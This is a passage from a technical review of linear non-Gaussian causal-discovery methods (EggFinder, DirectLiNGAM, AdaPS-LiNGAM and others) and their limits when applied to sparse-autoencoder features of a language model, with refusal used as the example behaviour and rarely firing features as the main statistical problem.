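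This argument also assumes faithfulness, meaning that two variables are uncorrelated only because of the graph's structure, never because influences along different paths cancel. In the example, x₁ influences x₃ directly with strength 0.8 and through x₂ with strength 1.5 × (−1.3) = −1.95. If the direct strength were 1.95 instead, the two influences would cancel, leaving x₃ = −1.3e₂ + e₃. Then x₃ would be uncorrelated with x₁, stay in the pool and become the second candidate, even though both other variables influence it.

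Small samples produce the same mistake even without exact cancellation, because the test misses weak correlations. With 16,384 features and 100 prompts, if only one feature is truly correlated with the current pick, its sample correlation must reach about 0.45 for the test to remove it. The threshold is lower when many features are correlated with the pick, but weaker effects can still stay in the pool and become candidates. The 5% false discovery rate limits how many unrelated variables EggFinder removes, but not how many effects it keeps as candidates.

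EggFinder continues until the pool is empty, so it eventually accepts variables with very low scores. Its early picks are therefore more trustworthy than its late ones. Shimizu and colleagues leave open how to decide where the list should end.

### Results on simulated data

To test EggFinder with many more variables than observations, Shimizu and colleagues generated a random graph with 1,000 variables, 1,000 arrows and 171 exogenous variables. For each exogenous variable, they drew Gaussian values, kept the signs and raised the magnitudes to a power. A power between 0.5 and 0.8 gives a flatter distribution than the Gaussian, and a power between 1.2 and 2 gives heavier tails. For every other variable, they made the disturbance by summing h variables generated the same way, with h = 1, 3, 5 or 50. A larger h made the disturbances more Gaussian.

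The simulations used 1,000 data sets for each combination of h and sample size (30, 60, 100 or 200) and measured how often the first m picks were all exogenous. This happened more often with more observations and larger h, and less often as m increased. In many conditions, EggFinder found sets of more than ten exogenous variables, although it may not find all 171. Random guessing would get ten picks in a row right less than once in 40 million attempts. Even with h = 1, when the disturbances were on average as non-Gaussian as the exogenous variables, EggFinder identified a couple of exogenous variables.

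Sogawa, Shimizu and colleagues (2011) later published a journal version of the method, *Estimating exogenous variables in data with more variables than observations*. In his thesis, Sogawa ran the same simulation with 500 data sets per condition and reached the same conclusions.

These successes come from data built to fit the model. The equations were linear, the graph had no loops or hidden common causes, and for h above 1 the disturbances were made more Gaussian than the exogenous variables. Some exogenous variables were also very non-Gaussian. On average, about 43 of the 171 had a power above 1.6, which gives J above 0.0045 (a power of 2 gives J = 0.011). The first ten picks could all come from this group, so the simulation is weak evidence of how well the method works on a table whose exogenous variables are only mildly non-Gaussian.

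In a second experiment, Shimizu and colleagues compared EggFinder with the original LiNGAM method, using 500 observations and h = 3. For each of three graphs, they generated 50 data sets and recorded the median precision (the share of picks that were exogenous) and the median recall (the share of exogenous variables that the method found).

| Variables | Exogenous | EggFinder precision | EggFinder recall | LiNGAM precision | LiNGAM recall |
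|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 150 | 41 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

EggFinder was clearly more accurate than LiNGAM, but LiNGAM was a weak baseline. With 100 variables, 30 of them exogenous, random picks would have a precision of 0.30, and LiNGAM reached 0.32. Shimizu and colleagues explain that LiNGAM had to estimate at least 2,500 parameters from 500 observations. LiNGAM also doesn't assume that exogenous variables are the most non-Gaussian, an assumption these data likely satisfied.

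All three graphs had fewer variables than observations, so the comparison does not show how the methods differ when there are more variables than observations. Some methods for estimating a full causal order work in that case. *Pairwise Measures of Causal Direction in Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Models* (Hyvarinen, 2010) describes one built from comparisons between pairs of variables.

### Trigger genes in mice

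Shimizu and colleagues also applied EggFinder to liver samples from 60 mice in an experiment on TCDD, a toxic dioxin. The experiment had five doses, including zero, and four waiting times, with three mice for each of the 20 combinations. The data included the activity of 45,101 genes in each mouse.

The aim was to find the genes that TCDD affects first and that then trigger changes in others. Shimizu and colleagues proceeded as follows:

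1. They kept the 1,000 genes whose activity differed most significantly between the zero dose and the lowest non-zero dose after two hours.
2. For each of the 20 combinations, they subtracted the mean of its three mice from each gene's values, and then pooled all 60 observations.
3. They ran EggFinder, which returned 42 candidates.
4. They repeated the analysis on 5,000 bootstrap samples, which draw observations at random from the original 60 with replacement. Of the 42 candidates, 26 appeared significantly often.

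They judged the candidates using what biologists know about TCDD. In mouse cells, it binds to a receptor that attaches to a short DNA sequence called XRE, so a gene that contains this sequence is a plausible first target. EggFinder found seven genes with an XRE in a relevant region. One of them, CYP1A1, is well known to respond to dioxins. Another belongs to a signalling pathway of the progesterone receptor, which TCDD inhibits in rats. Too little is known about the other five to say whether they are first targets.

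The rediscovery of CYP1A1 is mildly encouraging, since 42 random picks from the 1,000 genes would include it only 4% of the time. Shimizu and colleagues acknowledge that XRE is so short that it occurs in many irrelevant places, but they do not report how many of the 1,000 preselected genes contain it, so we cannot tell whether the count of seven is more than chance would produce. The bootstrap measures only whether a gene keeps appearing on the list, not whether it belongs there. Testing the candidates would require altering the genes and observing what changes downstream, and Shimizu and colleagues propose the seven as good candidates for such experiments.

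The preselection also weakens the link between the candidates and TCDD, because it compared only six mice, three at each dose. Even if TCDD had no effect, about 1,000 of the 45,101 genes would have p-values below 0.022, so some of the selected genes may be unrelated to the chemical.

Subtracting the group means then removed the average effect of each dose and waiting time, leaving only the differences between mice that received the same treatment. EggFinder therefore searched for the origins of those differences. The differences can be traced to the genes that TCDD affects first only if the same causal structure produces both the differences and the treatment effects, and Shimizu and colleagues assume that the structure is the same in all 20 groups. The subtraction also makes the data more Gaussian, because each new value is two thirds of one mouse's measurement minus one third of each of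 the other two, and this mixing halves the excess kurtosis.

An investigator studying refusals would also need to preselect features, for example those that differ between refused and answered prompts, because exogenous features may have nothing to do with refusal. This preselection could remove a feature's measured causes from the analysis and make the feature look exogenous.

### Other gene data

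In his thesis, Sogawa describes a smaller application, to breast-cancer cells treated with two growth factors. EggFinder selected three candidates, HBEGF, JUN and NAB2, from 62 genes that an earlier analysis had linked to both treatments. The data covered 55 combinations of growth factor, dose and time. JUN binds to FOS, which the earlier study had identified as a master regulator of the cells' fate, and the proteins of the other two genes also interact with parts of the relevant pathway. Sogawa presents the three as genes worth examining. The data are a weak test of the method because there were barely more genes than observations, and because the time since treatment probably affected many genes at once, which would violate the assumption of independent disturbances.

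The 2009 study by Sogawa and colleagues gives some indication of how stable the candidates are across sets of samples. They analysed breast tumours of three grades of malignancy, with 68, 166 and 55 samples. For each pair of grades, they selected the 1,000 genes that differed most between the two and ran EggFinder on each grade separately. In all three pairs, the two lists of candidates, which came from different patients, had at most one gene in common.

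Sogawa and colleagues interpret the differences as biological. They conclude that the most malignant tumours have characteristic exogenous genes, because two analyses of those tumours, each using a different set of 1,000 genes, had 12 candidates in common. But both analyses used the same 55 samples, and their gene sets shared 616 genes, so some agreement was to be expected. The small overlap between grades could also mean that the genes EggFinder selects change with the sample even when the causes do not. Running EggFinder on two random halves of the 166 middle-grade samples and comparing the lists would have shown how much of the disagreement is due to chance. An investigator could split a set of prompts in the same way.

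## Ordering variables by regression when observations are few

EggFinder discards every variable that is correlated with one of its picks, so it cannot determine how those variables depend on one another. DirectLiNGAM keeps them and subtracts the linear effect of each pick before it searches again. Repeating this should put all the variables in causal order, which would show which features could be upstream of which others. But the procedure cannot finish with 100 prompts and 16,384 features.

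### Find, subtract, repeat

In the chain x₁ = e₁, x₂ = 0.8x₁ + e₂, x₃ = 0.5x₂ + e₃, the independence criterion picks x₁ first. Regressing the other two variables on x₁ leaves the residuals r₂ = e₂ and r₃ = 0.5r₂ + e₃. These form a shorter chain with the same coefficient, in which r₂ is exogenous, so the second round picks x₂ and x₃ comes last. *A direct method for estimating a causal ordering* (Shimizu, Hyvärinen and colleagues, 2014) proves that removing an exogenous variable from any LiNGAM leaves residuals that follow a smaller LiNGAM with the same causal order.

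A variable's position in the order does not show whether it is exogenous. The second variable picked may be another exogenous variable, or it may be an effect, like x₂, whose causes the procedure has already subtracted. Correlations distinguish the two cases if the order is correct and no influences cancel, because an exogenous variable is then uncorrelated with everything placed before it, while an effect is correlated with its causes.

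Mistakes carry over from one round to the next. If sampling error puts x₂ first, the residual for x₁ includes a multiple of e₂, and every later comparison uses that residual. Shimizu and colleagues expect such mistakes mainly when a variable's causes influence it only weakly.

### Why the residuals run out

They also write that DirectLiNGAM can handle more variables than observations, because it needs only covariances between variables. The proof by Yanashima and colleagues that it cannot complete the order in that case rests on geometry, which a small example shows. Suppose four features have these values on three prompts, after subtraction of each feature's mean:

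x₁ = (1, −1, 0)
x₂ = (1, 1, −2)
x₃ = (2, 0, −2)
x₄ = (0, 1, −1)

Each list adds up to zero, so all four vectors lie in a plane. If the procedure picks x₁ first, regression on x₁ leaves residuals of (1, 1, −2) for x₂, (1, 1, −2) for x₃ and (0.5, 0.5, −1) for x₄. These all lie on one line, so regressing on any one of them reduces the other two to zero, and the procedure cannot order those two. The same would happen with almost any numbers, whatever the causal structure.

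In general, n centred observations span at most n − 1 dimensions and each subtraction removes one of them, so all the residuals are zero after at most n − 1 steps. With 100 prompts, DirectLiNGAM can therefore place at most 99 of the 16,384 features in the order.

The residuals degrade before they reach zero. Regressing a feature on t unrelated features removes, on average, a fraction t/99 of its sample variance. Chance correlations therefore remove about 10% of the feature's variance after ten steps and half after fifty.

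The first few steps therefore still work, and they matter most to someone who only wants exogenous variables. But the procedure may not choose all of these variables first, because once it has subtracted x₁, it can choose an effect of x₁ before another exogenous variable. If the table contains more than 99 exogenous features, the procedure cannot list them all.

### Ridge regression

An early fix replaces ordinary least squares with ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients. *Learning LiNGAM based on data with more variables than observations* (Shimizu, 2012) used a small penalty of 0.01. The penalty keeps the residuals from becoming exactly zero, so the search can continue to the last variable. The later part of the order is still hard to trust, because once the predictors span all the available dimensions, the residuals are nonzero only because of the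 penalty.

Shimizu also replaced the estimate of mutual information, which needs many observations, with correlations that involve tanh, an S-shaped function that compresses large values. For each candidate and residual, the method adds the absolute correlation between the tanh of the candidate and the residual to the absolute correlation between the candidate and the tanh of the residual. The candidate with the lowest total comes next in the order. After ordering the variables, the method narrows the possible causes of each one to at most n − 1 and decides which arrows to keep using lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

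The test used 1,001 simulated data sets, each with 100 variables and 30 observations. On average, each variable had direct links to two others in some data sets and to five in the rest. For comparison, Shimizu regressed every variable on all the others with lasso and with the elastic net, which combines lasso and ridge regression, and counted every non-zero coefficient as an effect. The table below gives medians. Accuracy is the share of reported effects that were real, and coverage is the share of real effects that the method reported. A total effect includes influence through intermediate variables.

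| Method | Direct effects: accuracy | Direct effects: coverage | Total effects: accuracy | Total effects: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.017 | 0.086 | 0.404 | 0.085 |
| Lasso | 0.063 | 0.829 | 0.462 | 0.303 |
| Elastic net | 0.047 | 0.912 | 0.490 | 0.473 |
| Ridge LiNGAM | 0.104 | 0.489 | 0.54 | 0.142 |

Ridge LiNGAM had the highest accuracy, but about nine in ten of the direct effects it reported were false. Total effects are more relevant to a search for upstream features, since they show whether any path leads from one variable to another. Of the total effects the method reported, 54% were real, compared with 40% for guesses, and it missed six out of seven real ones. Shimizu concludes that the method is better suited than the alternatives to setting priorities for experiments, which is a reasonable use of a ranking only somewhat better than chance.

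The score becomes less reliable in a larger table. With 100 observations, each unrelated feature adds a little to a candidate's total by chance, and the amount depends on the shape of the candidate's distribution. The part that comes from the candidate's tanh is about 0.012 for a standardized uniform variable and 0.029 for a double-exponential one. Over 16,383 unrelated features, that adds up to about 200 and 480, while a real cause can add at most 2. If most features are unrelated, a uniform effect would therefore rank ahead of a double-exponential exogenous variable, and the ranking would mostly reflect the shapes of the distributions.

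### Adjusting for a few variables at a time

Wang and Drton avoid the collapse by never regressing on more than J variables at once, where J is an assumed upper limit on how many direct causes any variable has. Each regression starts again from the original data. To choose the next variable, their algorithm does the following:

1. For each unplaced variable v, form every set C of J variables that already have a place in the order. If there are fewer than J, use all of them.
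2. Regress v on C, and compute τ from the residual of v to every other unplaced variable u.
3. For each u, keep the smallest |τ| over all the sets C. The score of v is the largest of these values over all u.
4. Place the variable with the lowest score next.

If all the direct causes of v have been placed, one of the sets contains them all. Regressing v on this set leaves only the disturbance of v, so τ is zero for every u. If a direct cause of v is still unplaced, no choice of C makes τ zero for every u when the disturbances are generic. τ also stays above zero when C lacks a common cause of v and u, so v does not wrongly qualify when the adjustment set is too small.

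The number of possible sets grows quickly. With J = 3 and 99 variables in place, each candidate has 156,849. The algorithm reduces this number by dropping placed variables that no longer look like causes of v. In a long chain, that leaves only J + 1 possible causes, but in a tree whose branches merge towards a single final effect, it can leave half of all the variables. Having many sets also causes a statistical problem, because it makes a wrong candidate more likely to reach a small |τ| by chance. The limit on J doesn't help with the first pick, which involves no adjustment and still depends on the largest of 16,383 noisy values of τ.

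Wang and Drton prove that the probability of recovering the exact graph tends to 1 as n and p grow, provided that

log p = o(n^(1/(2K))).

K is the highest power in τ, so the recommended fourth-power version requires log p = o(n^(1/8)), meaning that log p divided by n^(1/8) must tend to zero as n grows. The theorem also assumes that the distributions don't have very heavy tails and that every real influence produces a τ sufficiently far from zero.

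This result describes an endless sequence of growing data sets, so it gives no minimum sample size for 16,384 features. Putting n = 100 and p = 16,384 into the formula would be meaningless because the result depends on unknown constants. But the rate does indicate how many more observations the guarantee requires as variables are added. Going from 128 features to 16,384 doubles log p, and keeping the ratio constant then takes 256 times as many observations.

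To illustrate the theorem, Wang and Drton simulated 20 data sets at each of several sizes, from 100 to 2,000 variables, with n set to three quarters of p (75 to 1,500 observations). Each variable had at most two direct causes, and they compared the estimated order with the true one. With asymmetric gamma disturbances, the estimated order became more accurate as n and p grew together, but it was less accurate at every size than with uniform disturbances. With Gaussian disturbances, it did not become more accurate, but it stayed better than chance. Wang and Drton suggest this is because τ still detects common causes that the algorithm has not yet adjusted for, which gives some information about the order.

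The algorithm has done worse in other researchers' tests. Zhao, He and Wang (2021), in *Learning linear non-Gaussian directed acyclic graph with diverging number of nodes*, ran it on graphs in which each new variable had two direct causes. With 1,000 variables and 400 observations, it found 5% of the true arrows, and 97% of the arrows it reported were false. They suggest that the algorithm may be sensitive to how the data are generated.

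The order of the variables can be useful even when the list of arrows is not. Yanashima and colleagues tested the algorithm with 100 variables and 100 observations, on graphs where each variable had at most three direct causes, which is the algorithm's limit. On average, it placed the effect before the cause for 69 arrows, the fewest of the three methods they compared. These graphs have about 197 arrows, so a random order would reverse about 98. With 2,000 observations, the algorithm still reversed 55.

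### The active boundary

Yanashima and colleagues propose AdaPS-LiNGAM ("adaptive predecessor selection"), which keeps DirectLiNGAM's search but regresses each unplaced variable on only some of the placed ones. The regression needs only those in the unplaced variable's active boundary. A placed variable j is in the active boundary of an unplaced variable i if a directed path leads from j to i and every variable after j on that path is unplaced.

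In the chain x₁ → x₂ → x₃, suppose the ordering contains only x₁ so far. The active boundary of x₃ is then x₁, which affects x₃ through the unplaced x₂. Once x₂ is also placed, the boundary is only x₂, because x₁ affects x₃ only through x₂. Regressing x₃ on both placed variables would give x₁ a coefficient of zero and leave the residual e₃, the same as regressing on x₂ alone. One predictor is therefore enough at every step, however long the chain is.

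Yanashima and colleagues prove that the active boundary is the smallest set that reproduces DirectLiNGAM's residual, unless influences along different paths cancel. With n prompts, no residual becomes zero if each boundary contains at most n − 2 variables (98 for 100 prompts) and the measurements of the variables in each regression are linearly independent.

The boundary can be large even when every feature has few direct causes. Suppose 128 exogenous features feed into 64 others in pairs, those 64 feed into 32, and so on down to one final feature. No feature has more than two direct causes. But if the procedure places all 128 exogenous features first, every one of them is in the active boundary of the final feature, because the procedure has not yet placed any of the features in between. The size of the boundary depends on how many separate influences flow from the placed part of the graph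 into the unplaced part.

Wang and Drton's random graphs have the same property. With at most three direct causes per variable, Yanashima and colleagues show that the expected size of the largest boundary is at least about p/4, which is 51 variables when p = 200 and about 4,100 when p = 16,384. They also give a more favourable case, in which the variables form layers of at most w variables and arrows run only between neighbouring layers. Placing the layers in order keeps every boundary at 2w − 1 variables or fewer. For 100 prompts, this guarantee requires layers of no more than 49 features, whereas an SAE has thousands in each layer.

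### How well AdaPS-LiNGAM works

The true boundary is unknown in practice, so AdaPS-LiNGAM estimates it by searching for a small set of placed variables that predicts the unplaced variable well, penalizing each additional predictor. The theorem about non-zero residuals assumes the boundary is correct and does not guarantee that this search finds it.

In their main experiment, Yanashima and colleagues held n at 100 and increased p from 10 to 200, with 100 simulated data sets per condition. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of reported arrows that are real with the share of real arrows that the method finds. A score of 1 is perfect. With 200 variables and uniform disturbances, the mean scores were:

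| Average number of direct causes | AdaPS-LiNGAM | DirectLiNGAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.315 |
| 2 | 0.785 | 0.319 |
| 4 | 0.557 | 0.263 |

AdaPS-LiNGAM also ordered the variables better. In the sparsest graphs, which have about 200 arrows, it reversed 11 on average, compared with 77 for DirectLiNGAM. Wang and Drton's algorithm found 69% of the arrows in these graphs, but only 3.5% of the arrows it reported were real, partly because its cautious pruning can leave indirect causes in the graph. Some variables may also have had more than the three direct causes it allowed for.

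The results depend heavily on the type of graph and the disturbances. On the sparsest graphs, double-exponential disturbances reduced AdaPS-LiNGAM's score from 0.905 to 0.679. It scored only 0.445 on Wang and Drton's graphs with uniform disturbances, compared with 0.785 on other graphs that also have about two direct causes per variable. The larger active boundaries in Wang and Drton's graphs are a plausible explanation for the lower score.

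The score also depends on the penalty for additional predictors. A more lenient penalty reduced the score on the sparsest graphs from 0.905 to 0.546, mainly because 60% of the reported arrows were then false. With real data, an investigator would not know the true graph, so they could not check which penalty worked better.

A second experiment held p at 100 and varied n. On the sparsest graphs, AdaPS-LiNGAM scored 0.997 with 2,000 observations and 0.914 with 100, while DirectLiNGAM fell from 0.978 to 0.267. AdaPS-LiNGAM's advantage is therefore mostly at small sample sizes. With 2,000 observations on the densest graphs, DirectLiNGAM was slightly better, at 0.993 against 0.982.

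### Other ways to reduce the problem

Some methods split the variables into groups, order each group separately and combine the results. *Learning causal graphs using variable grouping according to ancestral relationship* (Cai and Hara, 2024) puts each variable in the same group as everything upstream of it. If the groups are correct, each group follows its own LiNGAM, and no arrow runs between variables that never share a group. But DirectLiNGAM still needs more observations than a group has variables. With 100 prompts, any feature with 99 or more upstream features would make its group too large, and a late feature in a language model could easily have that many.

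Zhao and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They first look for variables that influence no others, remove them, and repeat until they reach the top of the graph. With 1,000 variables and 400 observations, their method found 60% of the arrows, and 11% of the arrows it reported were false. Wang and Drton's algorithm had found 5% of the arrows in the same graphs. The drawback for someone looking for exogenous features is that these come last, after errors have had the most opportunity to accumulate. An exogenous variable that influences no others would be removed in the first round.

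### From two variables per observation to 164

Ridge LiNGAM, Wang and Drton's algorithm and AdaPS-LiNGAM all rely on a sparse graph. The first uses sparsity when it selects arrows, the second limits the number of direct causes, and the third needs small active boundaries. The highest ratio of variables to observations in these tests was 3.3, in the ridge experiment with 100 variables and 30 observations, far below the ratio of 164 for 16,384 features on 100 prompts. Zhao and colleagues reached 2.5 and Yanashima and colleagues reached 2.

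Computing time would also be an obstacle. With 200 variables, AdaPS-LiNGAM took almost ten minutes per data set on a single processor thread. Shimizu and colleagues estimate that DirectLiNGAM's computing time grows with the cube of the number of variables. If AdaPS-LiNGAM scales the same way, ordering all 16,384 features would take about ten years on one thread. Picking only the first few dozen features would take far less time.

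To stay within the range these experiments cover, an investigator with 100 prompts would have to reduce the table to about 200 features, or 1.2% of the dictionary, before estimating an order. As with the preselected genes, this could discard causes, including some that several of the remaining features share. Even a perfect regression on those features could not correct for a discarded common cause.

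## What rarely active features do to the score

The simulations in the last three sections used continuous variables, which take a different value on every observation. An SAE feature is exactly zero on most prompts. This violates LiNGAM's assumption of continuous disturbances. It also makes the non-Gaussianity score J depend largely on how often the feature fires, and much less on whether anything influences it.

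### How often features fire

An SAE's design determines the average firing rate of its features. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used SAEs with 16,384 features per layer, about 100 of them active on each token, so the average feature fires on 0.6% of tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) allowed 32 of 4,096 features to be active, which implies an average rate of 0.8%, and measured the same rate. In *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026), only 16 of 32,768 features are active per token, or 0.05%.

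Individual features differ widely from these averages. Clavié and colleagues found that firing frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies do, so the tenth most common feature fires about a tenth as often as the most common one. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined more than 600 SAEs and found that some features fire on nearly every input while many rarely fire. Typically only 0.02 to 0.04% of an SAE's features fired more than 90% of the time, but in one SAE 10% did.

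Many of the rarest features would never appear in a small study. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) sampled 2,000 features at random from the language model Apertus-8B to obtain 250 active ones. Larger dictionaries probably make this worse. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that SAEs learn the most prevalent concepts first and that larger SAEs add less prevalent ones. In line with this, about 70% of the features in their SAEs with roughly 4,000 units had matches in every larger SAE they trained.

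Suppose the investigator records 16,384 features at the last token of each of 100 prompts, with 100 features active at a time. If the firing rates follow Zipf's law, a rough calculation gives about 77% of features that never fire, 16% that fire on exactly one prompt and 7% that fire on more than one. J is undefined for the features that never fire, because they have no variance. That leaves about 2,500 "one-off" features, roughly 25 per prompt, and about 1,200 that fire on more than one prompt.

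### Rarity in the formula

The scores below are derived here from the definitions of kurtosis and J. Take a feature that has the same value on k of n prompts and is zero on the rest, and let q = k/n be its firing rate. Standardizing cancels the size of the value. The feature becomes √((1 − q)/q) where it fires and −√(q/(1 − q)) where it does not. Averaging the fourth powers gives the kurtosis,

q((1 − q)/q)² + (1 − q)(q/(1 − q))² = (1 − 3q(1 − q)) / (q(1 − q)),

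which would be 3 for a Gaussian variable. The same substitution in J gives

J = [q exp(−(1 − q)/(2q)) + (1 − q) exp(−q/(2(1 − q))) − 0.707]².

Both depend only on q. The second and third columns of this table give their values for 100 prompts. The last column is explained below.

| Prompts on which the feature fires | Kurtosis | J, constant strength | J, exponential strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 0.077 | 0.080 |
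| 5 | 18 | 0.048 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 0.021 | 0.046 |
| 25 | 2.3 | 0.0003 | 0.022 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

J cannot exceed 0.086 for any variable, and a one-off feature comes close to that maximum. A double-exponential variable scores only 0.0026, and the most extreme distribution in EggFinder's simulations scores 0.011. Any feature that fires on a handful of prompts would score higher than both.

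J then falls to almost zero at a firing rate of 23%. A feature that fires on 25 of 100 prompts has an average exp(−x²/2) of 0.691, which is 0.016 below the Gaussian value. The sampling error for a Gaussian variable is 0.012, so the feature looks almost Gaussian even though it takes only two values. If the model refused a quarter of the prompts, a feature that fired on exactly those prompts would rank near the bottom, even if it caused every refusal.

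J rises again above 23%, until the feature fires on half the prompts. Above half, the table repeats in reverse because swapping "on" and "off" does not affect the score. A feature active on all prompts but one therefore also scores 0.077.

### When the strength varies

Real features fire at varying strengths. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which generates artificial data for testing SAEs, draws the strength of each firing from a Gaussian and replaces negative values with zero. If the standard deviation is 20% of the mean, J at a firing rate of 25% drops from 0.0003 to about 0.00001, so moderate variation in strength does not make the feature easier to detect.

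The result changes when firing strengths are strongly skewed. The last column of the table gives the value that J approaches with many prompts if strengths follow an exponential distribution, with many weak firings and a few strong ones. The dip at 23% disappears, and a feature that fires on a quarter of the prompts scores 0.022. But J now falls steadily as the firing rate rises, so it ranks features with such strengths from rarest to most common.

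Which case fits better depends on the feature. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe SAE activations as sparse and heavy-tailed, while *ContextBench* (2025) includes some features whose activations have two separate peaks. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando take logarithms to stabilize the variance. This would reduce the influence of a few very strong firings on J, but it would not change J for a feature with only two values, because any transformation that keeps the two values distinct gives the same scores after standardization.

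### What EggFinder would return

On the table of 100 prompts, EggFinder's first pick would be one of the 2,500 one-off features, all tied at 0.077. About 25 of these fire on any given prompt, and their columns are identical after standardization. If one of the 25 causes the other 24, it can't be identified from the table. EggFinder would keep one arbitrarily and remove the others, since their correlation with it is 1.

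One-off features on different prompts have a correlation of −0.01, so they all stay in the pool. The next pick is therefore a one-off feature from another prompt, and this repeats until the list contains one feature for each of the 100 prompts. The list would look much the same whatever behaviour the investigator was studying, because every prompt contains something unusual.

The correlation filter also lets related features through. Suppose a feature fires on ten prompts, and a one-off feature fires on one of those ten. Their correlation is 0.30, the highest any one-off feature could have with it. The usual formula gives a p-value of about 0.002, far above the Bonferroni threshold (5% divided by the number of tests), which corresponds to the correlation of about 0.45 mentioned earlier. At that threshold, picking a one-off feature would eliminate only features that fire on at most four prompts.

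EggFinder's more lenient correction would accept a p-value of 0.002 if about 750 features had correlations at least that strong. But only about 100 features are active at the last token of any one prompt, so this would almost never happen.

The p-value of 0.002 should be 0.10, because a one-off feature that fired on a random prompt would land on one of the ten prompts 10% of the time. An exact test would avoid this error, but the filter would then rarely remove anything. Even two one-off features on the same prompt would coincide by chance one time in 100, which is far from significant after correction. Most of the 2,500 one-off features would therefore end up on the list.

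Features that fire more often are only slightly easier to link. Two features that each fire on ten prompts must still share six of them to reach a correlation of 0.45, so a feature that accounts for half of another's firings would stay in the pool alongside it.

### When rarity is a clue to the cause

Ranking by rarity can be right. In a linear model with sparse disturbances, an effect fires whenever any of its causes fires, unless their contributions cancel, so causes are rarer than their effects. Suppose feature A fires on five prompts, and feature B equals A plus a disturbance active on five others. B fires on ten prompts and scores 0.021, while A scores 0.048. EggFinder correctly picks A and removes B because its correlation with A, 0.69, is high enough.

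The order reverses when an effect needs several causes at once. Suppose A is active when a prompt mentions a poison and B is active when it asks for a quantity. Each is active on 20 prompts, and both are active on four. A later feature C, active only when both A and B are, scores 0.054, while A and B each score 0.0007. EggFinder would pick C first, even though C is the only one of the three with a cause in the table. C has a correlation of 0.41 with each cause, so A and B would probably stay in the pool and appear much further down the list.

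An SAE can easily produce this second pattern because it sets a feature to zero unless its input is strong enough. One weak cause may leave the feature at zero, while two together push it over the threshold. A high J alone therefore doesn't show whether a feature is a rare cause or an effect that requires an unusual combination of causes.

### Requiring a minimum number of firings

The simplest remedy is to exclude rare features, which many studies of SAEs do for other reasons. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) sampled only features that fired at least 20 times in 16 million tokens. *ContextBench* excluded features active on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens. In a study of image models, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) interpreted only features active on more than 320 image patches.

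These thresholds ensure that there are enough examples to interpret a feature, but J can still give the rarest remaining features the highest scores. If the investigator requires at least ten firings in 100 prompts, features with exactly ten rank highest, with a score of 0.021. With a minimum of 23 and constant strengths, features that fire on half the prompts rank highest instead, so the ranking would depend on the choice of threshold.

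A high threshold also discards most of the dictionary. Under the Zipf calculation above, only about 120 of the 16,384 features fire on at least 10% of prompts. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Google's Gemma 3 represents its default assistant and assigned personas, using 42,500 samples and SAEs with 65,000 features in each of three layers. They kept only features active in at least 40% of samples at a given token between turns, or 60% for pronouns. After these and several other filters, including a steering test, 108 to 225 features remained per layer.

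That was reasonable for their purpose, because they wanted features that are consistently active when the model plays a role, and they designed their samples to elicit those roles. The same threshold would remove every feature specific to refusals if the model refused only a quarter of the prompts. An investigator could choose prompts so that the model refuses about half of them, but features that respond to one kind of harmful request would still be rarely active.

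### Scoring only the active values

Another option is to ignore the zeros and calculate J from the strengths of the firings. This removes the direct effect of rarity but leaves little data. For a feature with ten firings, the average of exp(−x²/2) has a sampling error of about 0.04, nearly as large as the 0.05 difference between a double-exponential and a Gaussian variable. Features that fire only once or always with the same strength would have no score.

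The strengths could come from a much larger set of texts. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) does something similar when it uses SAE features to find the topics of documents. It counts a feature only on tokens where its activation exceeds the 80th percentile of its non-zero values in the SAE's training data. But a score from general text would describe how the feature behaves there, where the disturbances and active causes may differ from those in prompts that lead to refusals.

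Even with enough data, a feature's active values can be non-Gaussian for reasons other than a lack of causes. If the signal behind a feature is Gaussian and the SAE keeps only the part above a threshold, the remaining values are strongly skewed. The shape also depends on the kind of feature. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the kurtosis of each feature's strongest activations and found 2.65 for features that respond to a single word and −0.08 for the others. In GPT-2 Small, 91% of the single-word features were in the first layer. A score based on active values might therefore favour early features, but the investigator already knows each feature's layer without the score.

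Leaving out the zeros also undermines the theory behind the test. If C fires only when A + B exceeds a threshold, a low value of A tends to go with a high value of B among the prompts where C is active, so the two causes are dependent in this subset even if they are independent overall. The correlation filter has a further problem, because two unrelated features that each fire on ten of 100 prompts are both active on only one prompt on average.

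### Comparing features that fire equally often

The investigator could keep the zeros and compare each feature only with others that have the same firing rate. Such comparisons have changed conclusions elsewhere. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared a new type of SAE with a standard one and found many features that had no close counterpart. Their median firing rate was 0.8 to 1.0% of tokens, compared with at least 2.5% for the features that the two SAEs shared. Matching on firing rate showed that this difference accounted for a substantial part of the apparent novelty. Zhang and Wang used the same kind of control and still found that the features that contribute most to an SAE's activations were harder to interpret than the rest.

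Matching features by firing rate makes comparisons of J fair but leaves little to compare. Two features that each fire at a constant strength on ten prompts have exactly the same score, whatever their causes. Scores within a matched group differ only because of the firing strengths, so this approach has the same small-sample problem as the previous remedy. Matching is more useful as a check. If ranking by J predicts which features drive a behaviour, but not among features with equal firing rates, the investigator could have ranked them by rarity instead.

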